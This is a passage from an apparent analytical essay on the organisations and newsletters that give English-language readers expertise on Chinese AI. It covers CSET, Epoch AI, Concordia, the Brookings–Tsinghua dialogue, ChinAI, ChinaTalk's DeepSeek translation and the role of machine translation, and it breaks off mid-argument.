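CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had added $42 million, taking CSET's total funding above $100 million for 2019 to 2025. But Open Philanthropy lists two grants for 2021, $8 million in January and $38.9 million in August, totalling about $47 million. CSET may have left out part of the January grant. Either way, CSET had roughly $15–20 million a year, at least as much as the generous guess above for Title VI spending on China studies at all American universities combined.

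Murdick, by then the director, said this kind of funding let researchers choose the most important topics instead of chasing short-term projects. By the time of the announcement, CSET had over 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former staff were working at the National Security Council, in Congress and in the White House science office. CSET has therefore trained people who know something about both fields and then moved into government, which may matter more than any single report.

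### Who runs it and pays for it now

Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and still had that title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. She has experience on both sides, with a degree in chemical engineering, a diploma in languages, a master's in security studies, her time in Beijing, and two years on OpenAI's board. CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People’s Voice* puts the center's current staff at about 50.

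CSET's funding has become harder to trace. Its *Funding Policy* names Open Philanthropy as the only donor to have given more than $10 million in total, but the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list it among that year's donors. The largest donors in 2025 were Craig Falls and Google.org, who each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Since the 2021 agreement ran to 2025, CSET may still have been spending Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. The published donation bands are too wide to show whether the new gifts could replace those grants.

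If Open Philanthropy has stopped paying, there is less reason to worry that its beliefs about AI affect whom CSET hires. But several of the remaining donors sell technology. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $100,000 in 2025. Nvidia, which opposes tight chip controls, gave less than $15,000, too little to buy much influence. Google.org's gift raises a more serious question, because Google competes with Chinese AI companies. CSET requires staff to disclose outside interests and may take them off a project if there is a conflict. Those rules cover only individuals' interests, so they would not prevent CSET as an institution from gradually avoiding topics its donors disliked.

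### Translation and data

Ben Murphy, who spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst and translation manager, runs CSET's in-house translation team. CSET's page on him links to several reports built on its Chinese sources. One of them, *Chokepoints*, put into English a 2018 series in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* about 35 technologies China depended on importing. Anyone designing export controls would have wanted to read this open discussion of where foreign pressure would hurt China, but the English version came out in May 2022, four years later.

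The team also keeps Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which is free. If translators switched between "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, an analyst who reads only English could think Beijing had changed its policy.

Translators can't keep up with everything, so CSET's data arm, the Emerging Technology Observatory, built a search tool called Scout. It gathers, tags and summarises articles from selected Chinese outlets and links to machine translations. The observatory's *Introducing Scout* says that, besides the language barrier, foreigners struggle with the volume of Chinese writing on technology, and most don't know which outlets to read. It says newsletters such as ChinAI and ChinaTalk already help.

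Machine translation has lowered the language barrier since 2019, but it doesn't help outsiders identify which documents matter. CSET partly solves this by choosing the outlets for Scout, so Scout's users depend on CSET's judgement of what Chinese insiders take seriously.

CSET's Chinese-reading researchers disagree that China has little interest in AGI. In November 2025, Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote in *The Diplomat* that Westerners had started to treat large models like DeepSeek's as China's only path to AGI, when Chinese researchers were seriously pursuing several others. Dean Ball and Dan Wang remarked on China's limited interest in AGI the following month. CSET says its team published multiple reports showing that China is "aggressively pursuing" AGI. These reports don't establish what Xi thinks, but they were available in English, so writers generalising about Chinese ambitions could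 have checked them.

### From army contracts to Congress

The Chinese military publishes award notices for many of its unclassified contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used these notices to find out who supplies the military with AI. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work.

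The researchers used keyword searches and language models to pick out 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024. A chain of language models then extracted the winner, the other bidders and the price from each notice, and people checked a sample. The 2,857 contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers used company websites and business registrations to look up every organisation that had won at least two, and counted subsidiaries' contracts toward their parents, which left 338 suppliers.

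State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutes made up 11 of the top 15. But almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state companies or research institutions. Few of them were under American sanctions, so if Washington restricts only the old state arms companies, the military can still buy from many others.

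The findings are narrower than the phrase "civilian AI" in the subtitle suggests. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state, and their data included no classified contracts. The 2,090 notices that gave a price averaged about $256,000 and totalled $535.5 million, a tiny sum beside a Chinese military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Notices rose from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent rather than the 16 percent printed in the paper.

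The study reached lawmakers quickly. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive on it, and in October 2025 CSET held a conference based partly on it. The main speaker was John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. CSET says the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a package of bills to tighten restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by two of the study's three researchers, discusses the bills and draws on the procurement documents.

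That is an unusually clear path from Chinese documents to a debate in Congress, though much of the account comes from CSET itself. Whether the study changed anything is less clear, because Moolenaar's committee was already suspicious of Chinese technology companies, and a politician who wants tighter controls will welcome evidence for them. A bill whose wording changed because of the data would be better evidence of the study's influence, for example one that covered companies with no declared state ownership.

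The article on the bills also tests CSET's rule that it provides analysis and doesn't advocate policies. The article probably complies, because the rule lets researchers assess which actions would promote security. But a reader in Beijing is unlikely to notice the difference between making the case for limiting chips and advocating limits.

CSET's earlier *Silicon Twist* used the same kind of source. It examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. That is too few chips to train a frontier model, but the contracts showed that Chinese military buyers could get American chips. Both studies help Washington decide whether controls would slow the Chinese military. Neither examines how Beijing would respond to being slowed, which is the part that affects the risk of war.

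### What job adverts reveal

CSET also studied Chinese job adverts. For *China's AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues (2022) worked with AMPLYFI, a British machine-learning company, to collect 6.8 million postings from four national job boards. More than 30 percent, or over two million, counted as AI or AI-related. The definition was broad, covering some non-technical jobs and people who could work on an AI product with a little extra training. About 955,000 of these postings were for technical jobs. In the core group, which included software developers and computer scientists, only about 36,000 adverts, or 10 percent, contained an AI keyword.

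Quoting the 30 percent figure alone would give a greatly exaggerated picture of Chinese AI. The researchers warned against most direct comparisons with the United States because the two countries' job-board data weren't equally representative.

Epoch AI is a frontier AI research group that mainly studies models, chips and trends in computing power, but it has also studied Chinese job adverts. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They reasoned that companies have to tell applicants roughly what the work is, so adverts can reveal plans and shortages that don't appear in technical papers.

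| | CSET | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | 6.8 million | 1,604 |
| Source | Four national job boards | Six AI companies |
| Collected | April to July 2021 | June 2026 |
| Published | November 2022 | 24 June 2026 |
| Best suited to | Pay, education and location across the workforce | Chips, products and hiring at leading labs |

CSET published its data more than a year after collecting it, while Epoch published a day after its final snapshot. Epoch's project was much smaller, but speed matters when AI is changing this fast. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the CSET report, so demand for AI skills began to change almost as soon as readers saw the data. (*Assessing China’s AI Workforce*, a follow-up report by Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, gives the collection months for the CSET data.)

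Epoch's most useful findings concern chips. One ByteDance job advert sought an engineer to speed up its models with Nvidia's software, so the company was evidently still using Nvidia chips. Another favoured applicants with experience of Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Z.ai boasted that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, but that model was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the first and most expensive stage of training large models.

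If they are right, a war over Taiwan would hurt Chinese AI as well as American AI, since TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. That gives Beijing some reason to avoid a war, at least until domestic chips improve. The adverts can't show how strong this reason is, because they don't list how many chips of each kind a company has. They also don't show whether Chinese startups rent computing power abroad, which is a way around export controls.

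The adverts also complicate Wang's claim that Chinese companies care more about robots than superintelligence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Z.ai were hiring for robotics, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were not. One of Alibaba's robotics adverts listed a passion for AGI as a bonus. Large companies with factories and suppliers can do both, while DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on language models.

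Wu and colleagues also found that American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience and Chinese labs for 1.6. Almost half of this gap comes from counting adverts with no stated requirement as zero; among adverts that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. To explain the rest, Epoch's researchers point to Chinese government policy, which pushes universities to place graduates through campus recruitment, and to Liang Wenfeng's stated preference for ability over experience. Without this knowledge of Chinese institutions, an AI analyst might have taken the remaining gap as a sign that China lacks experienced engineers. A China specialist might have added more about how closely companies follow the policy.

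### Carnegie, Oxford and Concordia AI

The Carnegie Endowment, which published O'Shaughnessy's warning about AI hype, also has researchers who specialise in Chinese AI. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes China's leaders as acutely worried about falling further behind the United States and looks at evidence that Chinese attitudes to AI safety were changing. It first explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a document about *AI anquan* may be about preventing AI from escaping human control or about keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. An analyst who counts every use of the phrase as concern about catastrophe will greatly overestimate that concern.

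*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain and America set up in 2023. CnAISDA is a network of existing Chinese institutions rather than a new government laboratory, and its main job so far has been to represent China in international discussions. People abroad who hear that China now has an AI safety institute can easily miss this distinction and assume that a state agency is testing models.

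Oliver Guest, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote the study with Karson Elmgren, who had helped write *Silicon Twist* at CSET. The study is a good example of a mixed team, but it also suggests that the field is small. If the same few people move between CSET, Carnegie and the AI policy institutes, reports from three organisations may not be three independent opinions.

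CnAISDA's record since then is modest. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025, Chinese companies repeated an earlier set of safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was absent, and none of the Chinese companies that had signed the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies in other countries also complied unevenly, so the Chinese companies' failure isn't good evidence that China takes AI risks less seriously.

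Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, works on the same questions from inside China. It advises Chinese labs and policymakers on AI safety and explains Chinese work to foreigners. In 2025 it worked with Shanghai AI Lab, a major state-backed laboratory, on a plan for managing the risks of frontier models, and the lab published results from its own risk tests alongside the plan. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said that after ChatGPT's release some influential people had claimed China didn't care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them.

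Concordia's staff can talk to Chinese engineers regularly and learn which documents those engineers take seriously, which CSET and Carnegie can't easily match. The need to keep these contacts also gives Concordia a reason to present Chinese safety work favourably and to avoid subjects such as Taiwan. CSET's links to American intelligence and Congress probably create the opposite pressure. It makes sense to read Concordia's and CSET's reports together, especially when they describe the same lab.

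The Oxford China Policy Lab is much smaller and concentrates on people early in their careers. Kayla Blomquist, a former American diplomat in China, directs it. The lab publishes research on AI and US–China relations and runs fellowships for young researchers. People who train in both subjects before they specialise give up much less pay than those who retrain later, though the lab's fellows will need a decade or so to become senior advisers.

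### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run talks on AI and national security since October 2019. The talks are a Track II dialogue, meaning the participants are unofficial experts who can't make commitments for their governments. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. The talks dealt largely with military AI, including which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how people should supervise them.

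The participants found that they had to agree on what words meant before they could usefully discuss rules. Besides the trouble with *anquan*, a well-known example was China's 2018 statement at the United Nations that it favoured banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition covered only weapons that learned by themselves and that no one could switch off once launched. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so the ban would have allowed almost everything China or the United States was building. An American who heard only that China supported a ban might have thought the two countries were close to agreement.

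Such misunderstandings can do more damage in a crisis. Suppose both governments promise to keep a "human in the loop" for missile defence. One thinks this means an officer must approve each launch, while the other thinks an officer only has to be able to cancel one. When the second country's system fires automatically, the first will think the second has broken its promise.

In 2024 the dialogue published a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, with definitions that experts from both sides worked out together. They agreed on what the words mean in these discussions, but not on what either military may do. This is a small achievement for five years of talks, although the pandemic stopped much of the travel. The glossary will probably be more useful for discussing weapons than AGI, because the dialogue began three years before ChatGPT and concentrated on military systems.

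In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had been preparing for this kind of rule, and some had good access to officials. But other experts and governments had been pressing for the same commitment, so it would be a mistake to credit the dialogue with it.

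### Work that none of them does

CSET came closest to forecasting war with Foretell, a project in which a crowd of volunteers predicted near-term events in technology and security policy. Foretell aimed to connect those forecasts to larger questions that policymakers cared about, and the same method might be used to estimate the risk of war. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a forecasting programme for the American government that the University of Maryland helps run, and CSET didn't start a replacement.

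The priorities Toner set out for 2026 don't include war risk either. They are the American and Chinese technology industries, the US military's adoption of AI, tools for analysing scientific research, and the security and governance of frontier AI. Epoch, Carnegie's China AI researchers, the Oxford lab and Concordia publish on capabilities, institutions and policy, but they likewise give no probability of war.

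These organisations have decent reasons not to publish a probability of war. CSET promises analysis based on data, and there have been no wars over AGI to supply any. A probability would attract more attention than the research behind it, and critics would probably treat it as propaganda for one policy or another. Concordia might have to end its work in Beijing if it published an estimate of the chance that its own government will attack Taiwan. Participants in a Track II dialogue might also find it harder to talk frankly if their hosts had just published the odds of a war between their countries.

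These organisations have a bigger gap in the subjects they study. Their China expertise is mostly about Chinese technology: who makes the chips, who wins the contracts, what the labs are trying to build and how Beijing regulates them. Much less of it covers how Xi and the Central Military Commission would decide to use force. A reader of all CSET's work on military procurement would still not know whether Beijing would attack if it expected to lose the AI race. The specialists who study that question usually work elsewhere and are among those Lin and Kavanagh surveyed about Taiwan.

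CSET has already tried a format that could bring them in. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, which it described as a central subject among AI insiders but mostly missing from policy debates. Experts who strongly disagreed worked out where they actually agreed and differed, and what data would help. CSET could do the same for war risk, with half the seats going to people who study the Chinese leadership. It would need to collect a private estimate from each participant before and after the workshop, and could keep individual answers confidential to protect anyone who still needs a visa.

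## Newsletters and translation

In 2019 Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, observed that when DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, Chinese outlets translated and analysed the news within a day or two (Ding 2019). The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes a summary of the rest of his argument, that most Chinese researchers could read English, "but the reverse is not true".

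Ding gave much of the credit to China's technology press, which is large and highly competitive. A Chinese website can win readers by explaining OpenAI, probably many more than an American website would gain by explaining Tencent. In English, research centres such as CSET and a few newsletters do the work. ChinAI and ChinaTalk are among the best-known newsletters.

### ChinAI

Ding left Shanghai for Iowa City at three and kept up his Chinese at weekend classes. As a master's student at Oxford, he interned at the new Centre for the Governance of AI, which preferred applicants who knew Chinese. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalls finding a 500-page book by Tencent and a government think tank on China's AI strategy, which few Western analysts had read. He translated sections and emailed them to colleagues, and in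 2018 the emails became a newsletter.

A typical issue of ChinAI links to a full translation of an article, white paper or blog post, with Ding's summary and some recommended reading. He likes what he calls "unsexy" subjects, such as cameras that spot defects in factory-made knives. One early translation was an essay by Li Guofei, a well-known Chinese investment writer, who had interviewed people inside Tencent. Li reported that Tencent's departments would not share customer data with one another, and that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on algorithms. Western headlines at the time said that Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI.

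ChinAI still does this kind of work. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) introduces an investigation of Chinese robot makers by the business publication *LatePost*. At a company worth more than 20 billion yuan, a robot spent 15 minutes trying to fold a towel and didn't finish. Unitree, one of the best-known makers, got more than 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from research customers and less than 10 percent from industry. Dan Wang may be right that many Chinese companies care more about robots than superintelligence, but anyone who judged their progress by share prices would badly overestimate it.

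The pieces Ding chooses to translate tend to fit his academic thesis that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy. In the robot issue he also mocks people who are confident about recursive self-improvement and keep moving the date of AI 2027. This doesn't make the translations less accurate, but a reader who learned about Chinese AI only from ChinAI would see more evidence of weakness than of strength.

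Ding's record on Chinese language models shows the risk. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview, he called overestimating China the most consistent misconception and put its labs one and a half to two years behind. He had reviewed 26 models from 2020 to 2022, so the estimate may well have been right for that period. He said the gap existed because the best Chinese labs had to meet commercial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment. A month earlier, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer had explained in an interview why it was starting DeepSeek, a lab that didn't have to make money quickly (Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023)). Ding's explanation suggested what kind of Chinese lab might catch up, but he didn't name one.

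ChinAI is free to everyone, and readers who can afford it pay voluntarily. It passed 10,000 subscribers in its fourth year, and ChinaFile later put the number above 14,000. Reletter's *ChinAI Newsletter*, a directory entry from June 2026, lists "hundreds" of paying subscribers. If there are 500, fewer than 4 percent of subscribers pay. Ding doesn't seem to want a mass audience. He wrote in ChinAI's fourth-anniversary issue that newsletters dominated by one voice can do harm if they get too big.

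### ChinaTalk

Jordan Schneider started ChinaTalk around 2017 in a dormitory at Peking University, where he was studying for a master's in economics. He also has a history degree from Yale. He has worked for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, according to FPRI, a think tank where he is a fellow. He was later an analyst at the Rhodium Group, a research firm. ChinaTalk became his full-time job around 2023.

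ChinaTalk now lists a staff of five. Lily Ottinger, the managing editor, has a mathematics degree and became fluent in Mandarin while teaching in Taiwan. Irene Zhang grew up between Beijing and Vancouver and studied Chinese politics at Stanford. Aqib Zakaria studied government and East Asia at Harvard, and Quinn Ennis studied physics at Yale. None of the five biographies mentions machine learning or a job at an AI lab, so the team's formal training is stronger on China than on AI. But its members regularly interview AI researchers, and Collins and Evans think outsiders gain interactional expertise through such conversations.

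Much of ChinaTalk's output isn't translation. In *Our Year in Review*, Schneider counts more than 150 newsletter editions and a hundred podcast episodes in 2025. The newsletter concentrated on Chinese AI labs and policy, while the podcast also featured Jake Sullivan on being national security adviser, the former CIA analyst Jon Czin on Xi's military purges, and historians on the Cold War. Of 12 posts on ChinaTalk's home page around April 2026, only two were mainly translations, and several were commentary on the Iran war and the Pentagon.

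ChinaTalk is unusual in covering both chips and purges in China, while CSET and Epoch AI mostly cover technology. Listeners still have to connect the two subjects themselves, because a China specialist and an AI researcher interviewed in separate episodes don't have to respond to each other.

ChinaTalk reported 65,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2025, up 60 percent in a year, and 10,000 to 15,000 listens per episode. The growth figure is doubtful because it implies about 41,000 subscribers at the start of the year, but ChinaTalk had claimed 50,000 in January 2025. The audience is still large for this subject. Schneider says the next-largest think-tank newsletter on the same platform has 35,000 subscribers, while Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations each have about 200,000 across all their email lists.

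ChinaTalk's money comes from subscriptions, advertising and grants. Sidestack's *ChinaTalk* gives the subscription price as $150 a year, which buys a weekly post for paying readers only. If 2 percent of 65,000 subscribers paid that much, the income would be $195,000, enough for about two analysts at ordinary think-tank pay, so grants matter a good deal. Past donors include Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, the US-Japan Foundation and the Andrew Marshall Foundation, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has also supported ChinaTalk. Schneider accepts only unrestricted funding, so donors can't order a report on a topic of their choice. He says this has kept the staff small. The reliance on grants also means that people who worry about advanced AI have helped decide which China newsletter survives, although nothing suggests that they have influenced what it publishes.

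Schneider wrote in January 2025 that "maybe three people" covered China's AI industry full time in English. He was asking for money at the time. CSET alone had many more people working on Chinese technology, so the number only makes sense if it counts just journalists and newsletter writers. More have started since, including Julia Chen, who spent most of her career in China's AI sector and now writes the newsletter Inferential Gap. Roots of Progress quotes her describing the same kind of asymmetry that Ding did.

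### The DeepSeek interview

On 27 November 2024, ChinaTalk published an annotated translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. The Chinese original had appeared in July in Waves, a branch of the technology site 36Kr. DeepSeek had just previewed a reasoning model, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch". DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Within days, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT, and technology shares were falling worldwide, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Fortune (2025) wrote that Liang had been relatively unknown until the week before.

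By then, American readers of the translation could have learned that Liang's goal was AGI and why DeepSeek cared so much about efficiency. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of how they designed and trained models, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, so they needed four times the computing power for the same result. DeepSeek was trying to close the gap by redesigning the model. Waves reported that one of DeepSeek's new designs cut memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount, and that running its V2 model cost about a seventieth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

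Liang also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both sides of the argument over export controls can use that remark, since it suggests that the controls were hurting a leading Chinese lab and that they had given it a strong reason to use chips more efficiently. He said the V2 team included no one who had returned from abroad, and he promised to keep releasing DeepSeek's models openly.

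A reader who believed Liang had good reason to doubt that Chinese labs only copied, or that they depended on engineers trained in America. An investor still would not have known from any of this to sell Nvidia shares in the last week of January, because Liang gave no release date and nobody knew how popular the app would be.

Some people noticed the translation before January. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a post on a small technology blog, discussed it on New Year's Eve. A former ChinaTalk guest commented under the translation that they had predicted in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, but now thought the culture of its AI companies had changed. The comment, which seems to date from before the market shock, is a rare case of a reader changing a stated view because of a translation, though this reader was already following the subject.

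The best account of who was surprised by DeepSeek comes from a July podcast by the Hoover Institution (2025). Amy Zegart, who studies technology and national security, said that DeepSeek surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but not the AI faculty she met at Stanford, who had followed the company for a couple of years. Elizabeth Economy, a prominent China specialist, had been at a meeting in California with people from American AI companies. She and some of the other China specialists there were surprised, but the people from the companies weren't.

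AI researchers could follow DeepSeek without reading Chinese, because it published its technical papers in English and let anyone download its models. The Waves interview mentions that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had praised DeepSeek's staff. If language were the main obstacle, as Ding's asymmetry would suggest, the China specialists should have known about DeepSeek first. They could have read Liang's interview in Chinese from July or in English from November. They probably missed DeepSeek because a hedge fund's AI lab didn't look like part of their subject.

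Zegart and Economy were recalling events from months earlier, and hindsight may have made DeepSeek's rise seem less surprising. DeepSeek also wasn't equally obvious to everyone in China. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek*, published the day after the worst of the selloff, that China's own AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Waves' report that DeepSeek started a price war among China's biggest technology companies in May 2024.

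Publishing a translation makes information available, but people absorb it only if they read it, believe it and use it to revise a judgement. Dan Wang discussed his book on ChinaTalk in 2025, so he presumably knew where to find its work, but his letter that December still made the general claim about robots and superintelligence. He may have known about Liang and thought him an exception.

Readers shouldn't have trusted the interview completely, because Liang had reasons to stress home-grown talent. Zegart's team later checked his claim by collecting data on 201 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, but 49, nearly a quarter, had spent time in the United States, usually a year. Both accounts can be right, since Liang was talking only about the V2 team, but his answer alone would have suggested that America had played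 no part.

ChinaTalk's own introduction repeated a doubtful number, an American analyst's "best guess" that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced Hopper chips. Two months later Schneider and colleagues translated notes from a private meeting of Chinese researchers and investors, who dismissed a similar figure. They thought DeepSeek had 10,000 older chips and perhaps 3,000 newer ones. Neither estimate is firm, but 50,000 chips would be evidence that export controls leaked, while 13,000 would be evidence that clever engineering could partly make up for them.

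### Chinese readers and Anthropic

Chinese AI researchers can read what American labs publish, but they can also misunderstand it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post from 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast. Liu expects AI to match him at his job within a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share advanced AI, and says that Anthropic controlling it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

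Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found that comments on Chinese technology sites were overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Several large Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically.

At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a Chinese acquaintance who reads machine-learning papers and works closely with researchers. She said Amodei believes that democracies should lead in a technology this powerful and therefore supports export controls against China. The acquaintance was baffled that this was the whole explanation. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as Americans, but look for a coordinated plot against China and miss how sincerely many Americans hold these beliefs.

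If she is right, more translation into Chinese won't fix the problem. It might help to have more people who can explain why an American would believe such a thing, which is roughly what Zhang did in Seoul.

Her evidence is one viral post, the people who chose to comment on it and a conversation. Anthropic has also funded ChinaTalk in the past, though the article hardly flatters the company. The post shows that at least one researcher at a leading Chinese lab sees advanced AI much like Aschenbrenner does, as something an enemy must not get first. But Liu's answer is to give the technology away, and he has no authority over China's decisions about war. An analyst might reasonably raise their estimate of how much Chinese engineers distrust American labs without changing their estimate of Xi's intentions.

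### Whether machines make translators unnecessary

In 2024 ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* presented an essay by a Chinese translator who had tested the tools of the time. Someone arguing online that bilingual children learn to speak later had cited an English abstract, which said there was "limited evidence to suggest" this. In academic English the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated it into Chinese as meaning that there was some evidence. If an American report found "limited evidence" that the United States had a decisive lead in AI, the same mistake might lead an official in Beijing to conclude that it had one.

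Leslie (2025) reports in *AI's Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers* that AI systems did at least as well as human translators on seven of 11 tasks in an annual contest held in November 2024. They beat people at translating English into Chinese. American analysts need Chinese translated into English, and good results in one direction don't guarantee good results in the other. But models have improved a great deal since 2024, and machine translation is probably good enough for most news stories and policy documents. Leslie notes that machines can still have trouble with tone, slang and cultural references, which are common in interviews with company founders.

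Human translators also have trouble with figurative terms. When Waves called DeepSeek a "catfish", ChinaTalk's translator guessed that the word came from a recent television drama. In Chinese business writing, a catfish is usually a newcomer that forces complacent companies to compete. The term comes from a story about fishermen who put a catfish in a tank to keep their sardines lively. A good language model would probably have explained it correctly.

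Careless English translations still appear. China on China's *Chen Danian returns, enters large model race*, from September 2026, calls the same founder Chen Danian, Chen Danyan and Chen Dawei. An analyst who searched for a wrong name could miss other coverage of him.

The newsletters have begun to divide the work between people and machines. ChinaTalk used machine translation for a long technical discussion in the notes on the private DeepSeek meeting and translated the rest itself. By October 2026 Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, was using an AI agent to compile and draft most of a weekly digest. Peng (2026) writes in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that he then checked the facts and edited it. The agent's sources that week included 68 Chinese-language stories, even though a public holiday had made it a quiet week.

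Choosing what to read is now harder than translating it, because there is so much material and nearly all of it is easy to translate. In July 2024, an American could not have told from the original headline that Liang's interview mattered more than hundreds of others about Chinese startups. ChinaTalk chose it because the staff had noticed DeepSeek's technical results and knew that Liang rarely gave interviews. An AI agent could have made the same choice if someone had asked it to look for labs with surprising results and secretive founders, but that person would have needed to know that this was a good question.

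Someone also has to judge how authoritative a text is. *Around the Horn (26th episode)* lists Chinese articles that Ding hasn't translated and says who publishes each one. The notes on the private DeepSeek meeting need the same kind of context. A venture capital firm hosted the meeting, the notes don't name who made most of the points, and some attendees may have had money in rival companies. The notes include an interesting but unofficial estimate of how many chips DeepSeek has.

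AI will probably get better at this as well. An agent can already look up who owns an outlet and whether anyone else has reported the same claim. It will have more trouble learning what insiders say only to one another, such as which official never reads his own ministry's journal. That may be the most important knowledge for judging the risk of war, and a translator with friends in Beijing can still get some of it.

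### Who the newsletters reach

People subscribe to ChinAI and ChinaTalk because they already care about China and technology. The AI forecaster who never thinks about Taiwan and the China specialist who had not heard of DeepSeek would learn the most from these newsletters but have the least reason to subscribe. ChinaTalk tells advertisers that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it, and that it has more than 200 subscribers at three leading newspapers. Both claims are promotional, though the second is specific enough to be believable. Journalists may be the most useful readers, since they can pass a story on to people who would never subscribe.

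Readers also tend to give more likes to commentary on American companies and American wars than to careful translations of Chinese documents. Of the 12 issues that Ding published between March and the start of June 2026, the one about Anthropic's views on competition with China got 68 likes, and no other got more than 28. On ChinaTalk's home page, a post on the Iran war called "Claude Just Opened the Strait" had 947 likes, compared with 326 for the DeepSeek translation. Likes are a poor measure of value, but a writer who needs subscribers will notice them.

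Paywalls keep some readers out when interest is high. ChinaTalk's translation of the private DeepSeek meeting was marked for paying subscribers on 28 January 2025, when many people wanted to know what the Chinese AI community thought. An official can easily afford a $150 subscription but may not bother to buy one for a single article. ChinAI avoids this problem by making payment voluntary, so it depends on contributions from a few hundred people.

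Both newsletters depend on very few people. If Ding took a job in government, ChinAI might stop. ChinaTalk credited six people with the DeepSeek translation, and two years later only two of them, Schneider and Zhang, were still on its staff list. Some of the others may have taken what they learned to more influential jobs, as CSET's former staff have, but ChinaTalk had to train their replacements. Schneider wrote at the end of 2025 that he didn't have the money to hire more analysts. A fraction of a percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026 would pay for several.

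Subscriber counts don't measure whether newsletters and translations change what readers believe. ChinaTalk could test this fairly cheaply by sending a new translation to a random half of its subscribers a week before the rest and asking everyone the same question during that week, such as how likely a Chinese lab is to match the best American model within a year. If 2 percent of 65,000 subscribers answered, each group would have about 650 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly eight percentage points in the share who think it likely. A second question about the chance of war over Taiwan would show whether readers who change their minds about Chinese AI also change their minds about war.

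## Does the lack of shared expertise explain the disagreement?

Probably only part of it. The argument that it does has three premises:

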